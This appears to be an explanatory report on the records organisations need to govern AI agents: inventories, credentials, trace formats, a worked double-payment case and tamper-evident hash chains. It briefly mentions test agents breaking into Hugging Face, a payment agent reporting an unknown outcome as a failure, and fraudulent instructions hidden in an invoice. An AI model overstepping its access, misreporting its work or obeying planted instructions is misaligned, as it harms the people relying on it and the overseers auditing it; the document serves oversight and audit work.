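# Evaluation data and audit trails for governing AI agents in organisations

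## What evidence does the governance of many AI agents need?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. The model itself only produces text, but other software can act on that text to change a database, send a message or move money. An organisation governs its agents by deciding what they may do, checking that they stay within those limits, and answering for the results to customers, regulators and courts. A manager can do much of this for one agent by watching it work, but with a thousand agents the manager depends on evidence: tests that staff ran beforehand, approvals on file, and records of what each agent did. Outside investigators also depend on such evidence, as they did after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

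### The parts of an agent's work

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. An email arrives from a furniture supplier with an invoice for £4,200 and a note that its bank account has changed. The agent's model cannot open the email or the accounts system by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and carries out the model's requests, which are called tool calls. One call fetches the email, another looks up the purchase order, a third replaces the bank details on file, and a fourth schedules the payment. Between calls, the model may write out some reasoning, such as that the amount matches the order. A run is all the work on this one invoice, from start to end.

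The transcript of the run is its text: the instructions, the reasoning where available, the tool calls and their results. A trace is a structured, time-ordered record that joins the transcript to events in the logs of other systems, such as the accounts system's own entry for the new bank details. The difference matters when the transcript and the logs disagree. For example, a transcript may end with a message that the payment will go out on Friday while the bank's log contains no payment.

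Before the company let the agent process real invoices, its staff would normally have run an evaluation, a planned test on set tasks under stated conditions, with a scoring rule. They might have given the agent 200 invoices, 20 of them with a fraudulent change of bank account, and scored each fraudulent invoice as a pass only if the agent referred it to a member of staff. Such a test covers the model and the harness together, so if someone later rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, the agent in use differs slightly from the one they tested, even though the model is the same.

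### Three kinds of evidence

Evaluations provide evidence about what an agent is likely to do, governance records about who allowed it to act and under what limits, and traces about what it did.

Governance records are the easiest for technical teams to neglect, because no software produces them by default. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises something, such as the release of a version. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or within a limited scope. An attestation is a responsible person's statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. In this scheme, each entry records who made the decision, the reason, the systems covered and any conditions, and refers to the supporting documents.

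Suppose the email about the new bank account came from a fraudster, and the £4,200 is gone. In the evaluation on file, the agent caught 19 of the 20 fraudulent invoices, so the finance department should have expected it to miss about one in twenty under the test conditions. That figure can't establish whether the agent missed this fraud or whether, for example, an employee changed the account by hand.

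The trace can settle that point, because it shows that the agent replaced the bank details at 10:14 and scheduled the payment at 10:15. It does not show whether the agent broke a rule. If the finance director had approved unattended changes for invoices under £5,000, the agent kept within its limits and the fault lies in the approval. If company policy required a telephone call to the supplier first, the fault lies with the agent, or with whoever left that policy out of its instructions. The policy document proves little about conduct, because a rule can be on file for a year without any software enforcing it.

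Organisations need evaluations even when they have a large store of traces. For common cases under unchanged conditions, counting past failures in the traces is a fair method, and often better than an artificial test. It doesn't work for rare cases. If no fraudster has written to the company before, ten thousand clean runs contain almost no information about how the agent handles fraud. Someone also has to decide whether to let the agent start before any traces of its real work exist.

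The different records also have to refer to one another. Suppose the finance director approved the version that staff evaluated in March, but the trace identifies a version with new instructions from May. Each record is accurate, but a reader has to compare them to discover that nobody tested or approved the agent that made the payment. An audit trail is meant to make that comparison possible. It consists of traces together with records of ownership, approval and change, which the organisation keeps so that someone else can reconstruct what happened. Ojewale and colleagues use the term somewhat more widely, for a ledger of a model's whole life, including training and evaluation. Their ledger holds only summary data about day-to-day use, with pointers to fuller logs. Much of the evidence about an agent is in those fuller logs, because a single run may contain dozens of consequential actions.

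### What changes with scale

Nobody has a reliable count of the agents at work in organisations, but the better surveys measure how far adoption has progressed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40% over the past year among those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, but hardly changed among smaller ones. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026 and found that 42% of their organisations were still testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding, and 15% had reached coordinated use of many agents at scale, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

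Actual counts come mostly from companies that sell software for agents, and they vary widely, partly because respondents do not agree on what an agent is. A Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT leaders found an average of 12 agents per organisation, while Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* gives 28. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey of 740 leaders, found that 51% reported agents in live production, but only 13% said they could easily recognise a real one. The much larger numbers are forecasts. Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that an average Global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, but its announcement does not explain how it arrived at this ten-thousandfold increase. It is therefore reasonable for an organisation to plan for hundreds or thousands of agents,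 though that many is not yet typical.

Official statistics do not fill the gap. ONS, the UK's statistics office, asks businesses about language models, image tools, machine learning and robotics, but has no separate category for agents. It also found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that workers sometimes use AI in their tasks where the firm has not formally adopted it. Neither finding is specific to agents, but both suggest that some organisations could not list their agents for an auditor, and an organisation can hardly keep records of agents it does not know about.

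As an organisation runs more agents, people can no longer review everything the agents do. If a company has 1,000 agents that each do 50 runs a day, and reading the record of a run takes five minutes, reading every record would take about 4,200 hours a day, the full working day of more than 500 people. Some companies have begun to let agents make changes without a human check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% either already allowed certain changes to live systems on automated evaluation results alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 56% includes organisations that were still preparing, so the share already doing this must be lower, and the large fall in one month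 may partly reflect who answered. Where a company does work this way, the evaluation replaces the human reviewer, and a faulty change that it wrongly approves goes straight into the live system.

The tasks that unmonitored agents perform have also changed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Someone may still catch a wrong answer from a search tool, but a mistaken payment has already taken effect by the time anyone notices it.

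Agents also pass work to one another. The invoice agent might ask a second agent to verify the supplier, which asks a third to search company registers. Each agent has its own transcript, and no single transcript covers the whole process. The agent that makes the payment may have received only the words "supplier verified, please pay", without being told who asked for the verification or what it consisted of. When the agents belong to different companies, each company holds only part of the record. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. Even if the bank is willing to pay for complete logs, the data is spread across several parties that do not share it.

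Agents also keep changing. A provider updates the model, an employee rewrites the instructions after a complaint, or an engineer connects a new database. Somebody probably remembers the changes to a single agent, but with a thousand agents, the only dependable record of which version was running on a given afternoon is a log made automatically at the time.

An organisation may need that account long afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with two invented but realistic cases. In the first, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product, and the complaint reaches the compliance team months later. The team must then find out which version of the model was answering customers, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix in between. In the second, a hospital group introduces an assistant that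 drafts visit notes, and several months later notices that follow-up on abnormal test results has been late for a cluster of patients. Its safety team needs the same facts about versions and approvals, as well as how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited. In many organisations this information is spread over engineering tools, configuration files, vendors' documents and email threads, and some of it was never recorded and can't be recovered later. This is one reason some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require automatic logging for certain systems from the outset.

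### Five qualities of good evidence

How much a test result, an approval or a trace can prove depends on five qualities.

- Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the records contain. Without it, the absence of an entry is no evidence that nothing happened.
- Integrity means that the record is still as its maker first wrote it, or that a reader can detect any later change. If it is missing, anyone who dislikes what the record contains can plausibly claim that someone altered it.
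- Attribution is the link from an action to a particular agent, its version, and the person on whose authority it acted. An organisation that lacks this link may know that the bank details changed and still have no one to ask about it.
- Timing concerns both the order of events in the record and how soon the evidence reaches someone who can act. When it fails, a reviewer cannot tell whether an approval came before the action or after it, and the harm may be complete before anyone looks.
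- Interpretability means that a competent person who was not there can work out from the record what happened and, as far as possible, why. (AI researchers also use the word more narrowly, for the study of a model's internal computations.) A company without it pays to store logs from which nobody can draw a conclusion.

Ojewale and colleagues name a similar set of properties for audit trails, and add that auditors must be able to search the records and have permission to see them. They also acknowledge a limit on the last quality in the list, since an audit trail can show the order of events but not that one caused another.

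An organisation can have any one of these qualities without the others. An unaltered log may omit half of what the agents did, and a complete log may attribute every action to one shared account called "automation". Improving one quality can also weaken another. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank records every reasoning step and tool call, the cost of storing and processing the data will be impractical. They draw a comparison with computer security, where analysts who receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, routinely miss the important ones.

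## What should an organisation record about its agents?

An organisation needs some records about an agent that last at least as long as the agent does, and others that start afresh with each run.

### Records that outlive a run

An inventory lists every agent the organisation runs. The entry for an invoice agent would contain a unique identifier, the agent's purpose, the person responsible for it, the model and its supplier, the current version of the agent's instructions, its tools, its permissions, and the dates it entered and left service. Ojewale and colleagues would also record any licence restrictions on the model, the uses the organisation has ruled out, and the people who may change the live system or return it to an earlier version.

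The owner should be a named person. If the inventory lists only "finance team", everyone in finance can assume a colleague is checking the agent, and perhaps nobody will feel entitled to switch it off at the weekend. Owners also change jobs, so the organisation needs a rule that someone must take over an owner's agents before the owner leaves. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems have access to, or who is responsible when one of them causes harm.

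An organisation should record the start and end dates of each agent's permissions, so that an investigator can find out what the agent could do on a given day. It also helps to list permissions by agent rather than by system, because this shows what they allow in combination. Suppose one manager allows the invoice agent to edit suppliers' bank details, and six weeks later another allows it to schedule payments. Each permission is sensible by itself, but together they let the agent send a supplier's money to a new account, and nobody decided that it should have that power. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the general risk that a series of individually authorised steps can have a combined result that no one approved.

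The agent's entry should also include approvals and waivers. If the finance director lets the agent change bank details without a telephone check for two weeks while the company replaces its phone system, the entry should give the waiver's end date. Otherwise the waiver may still be in force a year later, and nobody will remember that it was meant to be an exception.

The organisation also has to log every change to the model, the instructions and the tools. The scheme of Ojewale and colleagues assigns version numbers to instructions, tool definitions, safety rules and the document collections that a model searches, and records the author and time of each change. Engineers already track program code this way. They are less likely to track instructions edited in a web form, although one new sentence can change what the agent does with money.

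Some agents exist for only a few minutes, because another agent starts them to do part of a task. No employee could register these by hand. The organisation can instead register the template the software uses to create them, with an owner and a maximum set of permissions. The software can then give every copy its own identifier.

### Identity and shared credentials

When an agent calls the accounts system, the system can identify the caller only by its credential, such as a password or an access key. The log entry therefore records the name of whatever account the credential belongs to.

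Suppose 12 finance agents and an overnight script all use one account, "finance-automation". At 10:14 someone or something uses it to change a supplier's bank details. An investigator can compare the time with the agents' transcripts, which will probably identify the source if only one agent was running, but not if five were running and one transcript is missing. An employee who knew the password could also have made the change, and would have left no transcript. No later analysis of the accounts system's records can show who or what made the change, because the system never received that information.

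A shared account causes two further problems. Each of the 12 agents has every permission that any one of them needs, so an agent that should only read invoices can also pay them. And if one agent misbehaves, the company cannot cut off its access without stopping the other 11 and the script.

Some companies let an agent use an employee's own login, so the log wrongly attributes the agent's actions to the employee. It may show, for example, that she changed the bank details when the agent did. A better credential names both the agent and the person it is acting for, covers only the current task, and expires when the task ends. Researchers have proposed ways to add this to OAuth, the standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another, so organisations would not need an entirely new system.

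Accountability is harder to maintain when agents delegate to one another. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, agents pass on instructions and credentials through relationships that are rarely checked cryptographically, and accountability can be lost at each handover. If an accounts agent lends its credential to a payment agent, the bank's log will show the accounts agent making the payment. One remedy in their survey is ARIA, a governance model that records every delegation as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. They also cite an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes ordinary service accounts, access tokens and automated workflows, so it is a better guide to the size of the administrative task than to the number of agents.

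Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that in 2026 the US standards agency NIST, through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and they expect authoritative US standards to follow. Some companies have already begun identifying their own agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its web requests so that a website can distinguish it from an impostor. The signature does not by itself establish who wanted the request made or whether that person had the right to make it.

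### Joining technical events to human decisions

Most organisations already have some of these records, but engineers keep the technical ones and managers or lawyers keep the rest. Ojewale and colleagues mainly contribute a design that puts both in one sequence. Small programs inside existing tools record technical events as they happen, such as the end of an evaluation, the release of a version or a change of instructions. When the next step depends on human judgement, a person records an approval, waiver or attestation in a structured form. All these records go into a single store that accepts additions but no edits, and a hash chain makes later changes detectable.

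Every event has the same core fields: its own identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also has a free-form field for details. Because an approval and a release refer to the same identifiers, an auditor can filter for one deployment, sort by time and see which came first. For the invoice agent, whose May version nobody had tested or approved, this search would show an approval in March, a release in May and nothing in between. For high-risk uses, the organisation can also require an approval that covers the release before the release happens.

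The paper comes with a working prototype, written in Python, that records training runs, evaluations and requests to a live model. Compliance staff can enter approvals through a command-line tool without changing the application's code. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that the extra burden is modest, but they report no measurements of it. They leave to future research how auditors and regulators would use such a trail in practice.

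The design also suits a model better than an agent. It has no core fields for runs, parent runs or tool calls, so teams would have to record these in the free-form details, where two teams may well describe the same thing differently. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that real systems combine several components and that matching events across them needs common formats. Until those exist, an organisation can use this kind of ledger for its standing records and keep traces elsewhere, as long as both use the same version identifiers.

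### The trace of one run, field by field

Two efforts to standardise traces together cover most of the necessary fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols. It is one person's draft from March 2026, expires on 29 September 2026 and has no official standing, but it is unusually specific about what an auditor would need. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for recording how software behaves. It gives standard names to the fields that describe an agent's work, so that tools from different companies can read the same trace.

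Every entry in a trace needs its own identifier, along with the identifiers of the run and the agent. Each run should also have a pointer to what started it, whether that was a parent run, a person, a schedule or an incoming email. Sharif requires identifiers for the record, the agent and the session (roughly a run), and a pointer from each record to the one before it. That pointer establishes the order of events within a session but does not show why the session began.

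Each system records times from its own clock, so if two clocks differ by a second, a payment can appear to come before its approval. Sharif recommends recording times to the millisecond, forbids backdating, and requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. When several agents work together, he suggests using the moments of delegation to align their records.

The trace also has to identify the model and the configuration. Sharif requires the agent's version but makes the model's name optional, which is a weakness because a provider can replace the model while the agent's version number stays the same. He recommends that the first record of each session list the available tools and include a hash of the configuration, which is a short code computed from the configuration that changes whenever the configuration does. Matching hashes show that two runs had the same configuration,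 but nobody can recover the instructions from a hash, so the organisation still has to keep a copy of them.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the agent requested and the model that responded. The difference matters when a company requests a model by a general name and the provider directs the request to its newest release. The provider field is a best guess, because several services accept requests in OpenAI's format and a trace can list OpenAI as the provider when the model came from another company.

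The material an agent read is essential for understanding what it did next. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, a trace without the invoice shows that the agent changed some bank details, but not why. A web address or file name is not always enough, because someone may have edited the page or file since. OpenTelemetry has a field for the data source, but it makes the agent's instructions and messages "opt-in", so a company that keeps the default settings will not have them.

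A tool call and its result are separate events, and the trace should have an entry for each. Sharif records both and links the response to the call. He also allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied, and escalated to a person or a more senior agent. His own example, in which a payment agent sends £500, still falls short. The trail has six records over 1.2 seconds: the start, a sanctions check, the response to that check, the decision to approve, the payment call and the end. It has no separate response from the payment system. It includes the payment details only as a hash, so it does not identify who received the money.

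An authorisation entry should record which rule or person permitted the action, the version of the rule, and whether the check took place before the action. The trace should also include refusals, because an agent that tries a forbidden tool 40 times deserves attention even if it never succeeds. Sharif's format has an optional "authorization" field for tool calls, but it records the technical means of access, such as an access key. A valid key shows that the agent could reach the payment system, but not that anyone had permitted a particular payment. To show that, the record needs another optional field, which refers to the governing policy.

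When a person intervenes, the trace should show who they were, when they intervened, what information they saw and what they decided. Sharif's draft format has an optional entry for overrides of the agent, which records the person's role or pseudonym, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The format covers approvals less fully. When an agent refers a decision to a person, it records the reason and the recipient but has no field for the person's answer.

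A trace may also contain the model's written reasoning. This can be helpful, but it is hard to determine whether the reasoning accurately explains why the agent acted.

### How one identifier links several agents

In OpenTelemetry's format, a trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each span contains its own identifier, its parent span's identifier, and a trace identifier shared across the whole task. When the accounts agent calls the payment agent, its harness sends the trace identifier and the current span's identifier with the request. The payment agent's harness copies the trace identifier into its own spans and records the accounts agent's span as their parent. A search for that trace identifier then returns both agents' work as a tree.

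Honeycomb, which sells trace-analysis software, says every agent should record its work under its own name, not that of the agent that called it. The calling agent should record the handover, and the receiving agent should record everything it does after that. Honeycomb also advises developers to copy a failed tool call's error status to the parent span, so that someone who looks only at that span can see that something failed further down.

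These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that the ones for generative AI now have their own repository, and Datadog's *Open Source Hub* dates the move to June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that their status was still "Development" in August and that the new repository had no official release. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in successive versions before the move. One version added details of tool calls, the next covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and a later one separated calls to remote agents from calls within the same program. An earlier version had renamed the field for the model's provider. A company that upgraded at that point has both names in its archive, so an investigator who searches for only one will miss part of the record.

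Software described as following the conventions may follow them only partly. Some products use their own field names, and others use the right names with the wrong type of data. If a company adds a separate logging tool to a harness that already produces spans, it can get two spans for one action, which in a payment system looks like a double payment. A sensible precaution is to give the agent a small known task and compare the raw trace with what happened.

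The link often breaks between organisations. The trace identifier is a short piece of text attached to a request, and nothing obliges the recipient to keep it. Another company's system may discard it and start its own trace. If the agent hands over the work by email, there may be nowhere to put the identifier. The conventions for the Model Context Protocol cover both sides of a connection and the passing of identifiers between them, as Wang notes, but a common format doesn't give one company access to the other's records.

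Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial remedy called signed pointers. The second company publishes a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and hasn't changed, while its contents stay private. This works only if the second company made a record and the two companies agreed to the arrangement before anything went wrong. Sharif handles delegation less completely. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, he requires each path to have its own session and the delegation record to refer to that session. But his list of fields for a delegation record has no place for the reference, so developers would have to add one, probably in different ways.

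### An invoice paid twice

Suppose a company has an accounts agent that decides which invoices are due, and a payment agent that is the only one with access to the bank. Company policy allows payments below £2,000 without human approval. The accounts agent receives invoice 8841, for £1,860, from a cleaning company. The trace below joins both agents' records to the bank's log. Every row has the same trace identifier, which the company added to the bank's entry afterwards by matching the request number.

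| Time | Run | Who acted | Action | Result | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | A1, started by an email | Accounts agent, version 3.2 | Reads invoice 8841 | £1,860 due | Permission to read invoices |
| 09:00:11 | A1 | Accounts agent, version 3.2 | Asks the payment agent to pay invoice 8841 | Run P1 starts | Under £2,000 |
| 09:00:15 | P1, parent A1 | Payment agent, version 1.4 | Sends £1,860 as bank request K1 | Timeout after 30 seconds | Under £2,000 |
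| 09:00:17 | None (bank's log) | Bank | Processes request K1 | Paid | Company's bank mandate |
| 09:00:46 | P1, parent A1 | Payment agent, version 1.4 | Reports to the accounts agent | "Payment failed" | None needed |
| 09:04:20 | A1 | Accounts clerk | Answers the accounts agent's question about the failure | "Try again" | Clerk's role |
| 09:04:25 | A1 | Accounts agent, version 3.2 | Asks the payment agent to pay invoice 8841 | Run P2 starts | Clerk's answer |
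| 09:04:29 | P2, parent A1 | Payment agent, version 1.4 | Sends £1,860 as bank request K2 | Paid | Under £2,000 |

The full trace shows that the bank made the first payment within two seconds, but its confirmation never reached the payment agent. A timeout leaves the outcome unknown, but the payment agent reported it as a failure, and the clerk relied on that report. The second request had a new number, so the bank had no reason to treat it as a repeat of the first. The company can now ask for its money back. It can also change the payment agent to check with the bank after a timeout and reuse the same request number if it tries again.

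Each field contributes something to that explanation, as becomes clear when one of them is missing and the rest are intact.

- Without the parent run, the company has two payments by the same agent, four minutes apart. Did the accounts agent ask for both, or did the payment agent or some other agent start the second one?
- If the times are missing, nobody can tell whether the first payment had already gone through when the clerk said "try again".
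- The agent's version seems unimportant in this case, because it did not change. But without it, which other payments did the faulty version make, and is it still in use?
- Suppose the trace omits the material that the accounts agent read. The cleaning company may have sent two invoices for the same amount, for two different months. Were both payments in fact correct?
- The details of the tool calls include the request numbers K1 and K2. If they are gone, should the bank have recognised the second request as a repeat, and does it therefore share the blame?
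- Without the result of the first call, did the bank report a failure, or did the payment agent misdescribe a timeout?
- The authority column reveals that the software checked each payment against the £2,000 limit but never checked the total, which was £3,720. With that column missing, did anyone or anything check the second payment at all?
- Take away the clerk's answer, and it looks as if the accounts agent tried again by itself. Does the company need a stricter limit on the agent, or better information for its staff?

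Losing the bank's entry would do the most damage. The company's own records would then show a timeout followed by a successful payment, which looks like a minor fault that the clerk and the agents resolved. Nobody would ask the questions above until the cleaning company mentioned the extra £1,860 or someone in finance checked the bank statement.

### Who has to make the records

Several parties may have to contribute to such a trace. An agent's developer has to build in the logging, so that the harness records inputs, tool calls and their parameters, results, and the model's reasoning where available. The developer should also give users a readable account of what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent can seldom add information the harness doesn't produce, but it is responsible for adapting the logging to its own work. This includes deciding which actions should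 trigger an alert, protecting the logs against changes and controlling who can read them.

When several agents work together, software called the orchestration layer assigns tasks and passes messages between them. Its operator is best placed to keep records consistent across agents and companies, because every handover passes through it. For invoice 8841, the payment agent's developer had to ensure that the trace recorded a timeout as a timeout. The company had to obtain the bank's log and could have set an alert for two payments against one invoice. The operator of the orchestration layer had to pass on the trace identifier and keep the clerk's answer.

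This division works well when one company runs the orchestration layer, as many do for their own agents. It is less helpful when two companies' agents deal with each other directly, because there may be no operator above both. Without one, nobody is responsible for combining the two companies' records, even if each set is complete and accurate, unless their contract assigns that task.

### How much to record

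The case for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which fields will matter. The request numbers K1 and K2 would have seemed unnecessary before the double payment, and a company cannot record them afterwards.

Audit records take little storage. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 records a day needs at most about 7 gigabytes a year. If the earlier example company, with 1,000 agents that each do 50 runs a day, kept 30 records of 2,000 bytes per run, it would store 3 gigabytes a day, or roughly 1.1 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping 200 kilobytes of full text per run would add about 3.7 terabytes a year, though agents that write software for hours can produce far more text than this. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that complete logging would be impractically expensive, which is more convincing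 for the cost of processing and reviewing the data than for the cost of storing it.

The more serious objection to keeping complete traces is that they may include sensitive content, such as customers' addresses, employees' salaries and any password that the agent passed to a tool. A store of such traces is an attractive target for thieves, and managers could use it to watch their staff. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and that organisations should record access to the logs.

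The proposals differ in how much readable content they allow. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record and uses hashes instead. Ojewale and colleagues prefer hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. The double payment shows why hashes alone are not enough. The two payment calls differed only in their request numbers, but that made their hashes completely different, so nobody comparing the hashes could tell that the payments were for the same invoice. A hash can confirm that a document produced later is the original, but only if someone kept the document.

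Sharif permits a separate, access-controlled store for raw data, linked to the audit trail by record identifier, but he presents it as a debugging aid. An organisation would do better to treat that store as part of its evidence. The audit trail can contain the few readable details that an investigator is almost certain to need, such as the invoice number, amount, payee and request number. Full documents and messages can go into the restricted store, but passwords should not be kept in either place.

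Some companies save money by sampling, which means keeping only some of their traces. A company that keeps one trace in ten at random has a 90% chance of losing the one that explains a double payment. It is safer to keep the trace of every run in which an agent changed something, and to sample only the runs in which it just read data. But the software can't make that choice until the run ends. OpenTelemetry recommends making certain fields available at the start of a span to help with sampling, including the type of operation, the provider and the model, but none of these shows whether the agent will go on to make a payment.

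Sampling also makes gaps in the record harder to interpret. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If a company samples its traces, it can also mean that the traces were discarded, so the company should keep at least the identifier, time and agent of every run whose trace it discards.

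## How can a reader tell whether a log is complete and unaltered?

A log can mislead readers because someone changed it later, or because it was incomplete or false from the start. Cryptography is good at exposing later changes but helps much less with omissions and false entries, so the reader also has to ask who wrote the log and whether anyone else recorded the same events.

### Who writes the log

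Records of the payments for invoice 8841 could come from four sources. An agent can report on its own work, as the payment agent did when it told the accounts agent that the first payment had failed. The harness records the tool calls it carries out. A company can also send every tool call through a gateway, a separate program that checks and records each request before passing it on. The bank keeps its own log.

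| Writer | What it records | Faults it survives | Faults that spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of what it did | Few, apart from the loss of other records | Any mistake or false statement by the model |
| The harness | Messages, tool calls and results | A false account by the model | A bug in the harness, or an intruder on its machine |
| A separate gateway | Every request that passes through it | A faulty or compromised harness | A route around the gateway |
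| The system acted upon | Actions that took effect there | Faults in the agent, harness and gateway | Shared accounts, which hide who acted |

The bank's log would prove that £1,860 left the account twice even if all the company's systems had failed. But it contains neither the invoice nor the clerk's answer, so the company still needs the other records to explain the payments.

A separate program is independent only if different people control it. If one administrator can edit both the harness's log and the gateway's, a reader who distrusts that administrator gains little from having both logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that readers still have to trust the operator when the operator runs the log, even if the log accepts additions but no edits.

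The same applies to approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged an employee's confirmation. However, the firm's policy requires permission from its authorisation server, a separate system whose log has no permission for this email. If that log is complete, sending the email broke the policy, whatever the chat interface recorded.

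*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them. Three kept an append-only log, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but no human checked this particular finding.

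They also found incomplete records that nobody had tampered with. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness.

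### How a hash chain works

With SHA-256, a common hash function, every hash is 32 bytes long, and finding two pieces of data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. For the first payment of invoice 8841, the calculation runs as follows.

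1. The log starts from an agreed value, h₀, such as a row of zeros.
2. Entry e₁ is "send £1,860 as request K1". The software joins it to h₀ and hashes the result to get h₁.
3. Entry e₂ is "timeout after 30 seconds". The software joins it to h₁ and gets h₂.
4. Entry e₃ is "reported to accounts agent: payment failed". Joined to h₂, it gives h₃.

Suppose someone later changes e₂ to "bank refused the payment", which would excuse the payment agent's report. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets a different h₂, and therefore a different h₃. The auditor can detect the change even if they kept only h₃.

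The hash calculation has to start from exactly the same data each time. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in different orders, which gives a different hash and a false alarm. Sharif's draft format therefore prescribes a single way to write out each record before hashing it.

A hash chain can't reveal tampering by someone who controls all of it. The formula is public, so whoever changed e₂ can also calculate a new h₂ and h₃ and save them over the old ones, which makes the chain valid again. They can also delete e₃, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs, acknowledges that the chain in its own log reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

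The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the administrator cannot change them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent, numbers every entry and can supply the latest hash for storage elsewhere. Digital signatures also help, but only against people without the signing key. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key, so anyone who obtains that key can sign a rewritten chain. Each session also starts a new chain unlinked to the last, so a reader could not tell from the chains that someone had deleted an entire session.

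### Protecting yesterday's entries

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking records by their hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In 1997 Bellare and Yee addressed the problem of an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. They wanted a property they called forward integrity, which means that the intruder cannot alter entries from before the break-in without detection.

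*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to detect tampering using a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a separate trusted machine. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the original. Because the hash cannot be reversed, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will discover the deletion when it next receives the log.

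The scheme does not protect entries made after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey also pointed out that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. If the machine has a reliable connection, it can instead send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. This is usually simpler for a company's agents, which need a connection to work at all.

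Kelsey later cautioned, in an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them. That may not be the case in an organisation with something to hide.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest from the start. The operator must therefore be able to prove to auditors, at any time, that a particular entry is still in the log and that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. A classic hash chain allows such proofs, but Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving a randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype did it with 3 kilobytes.

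It did so by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the arrangement using an example with four records. The software hashes each record to get A, B, D and F. It hashes A and B together to get C, and D and F together to get G. It then hashes C and G together to get one hash for the entire log, called the tree head.

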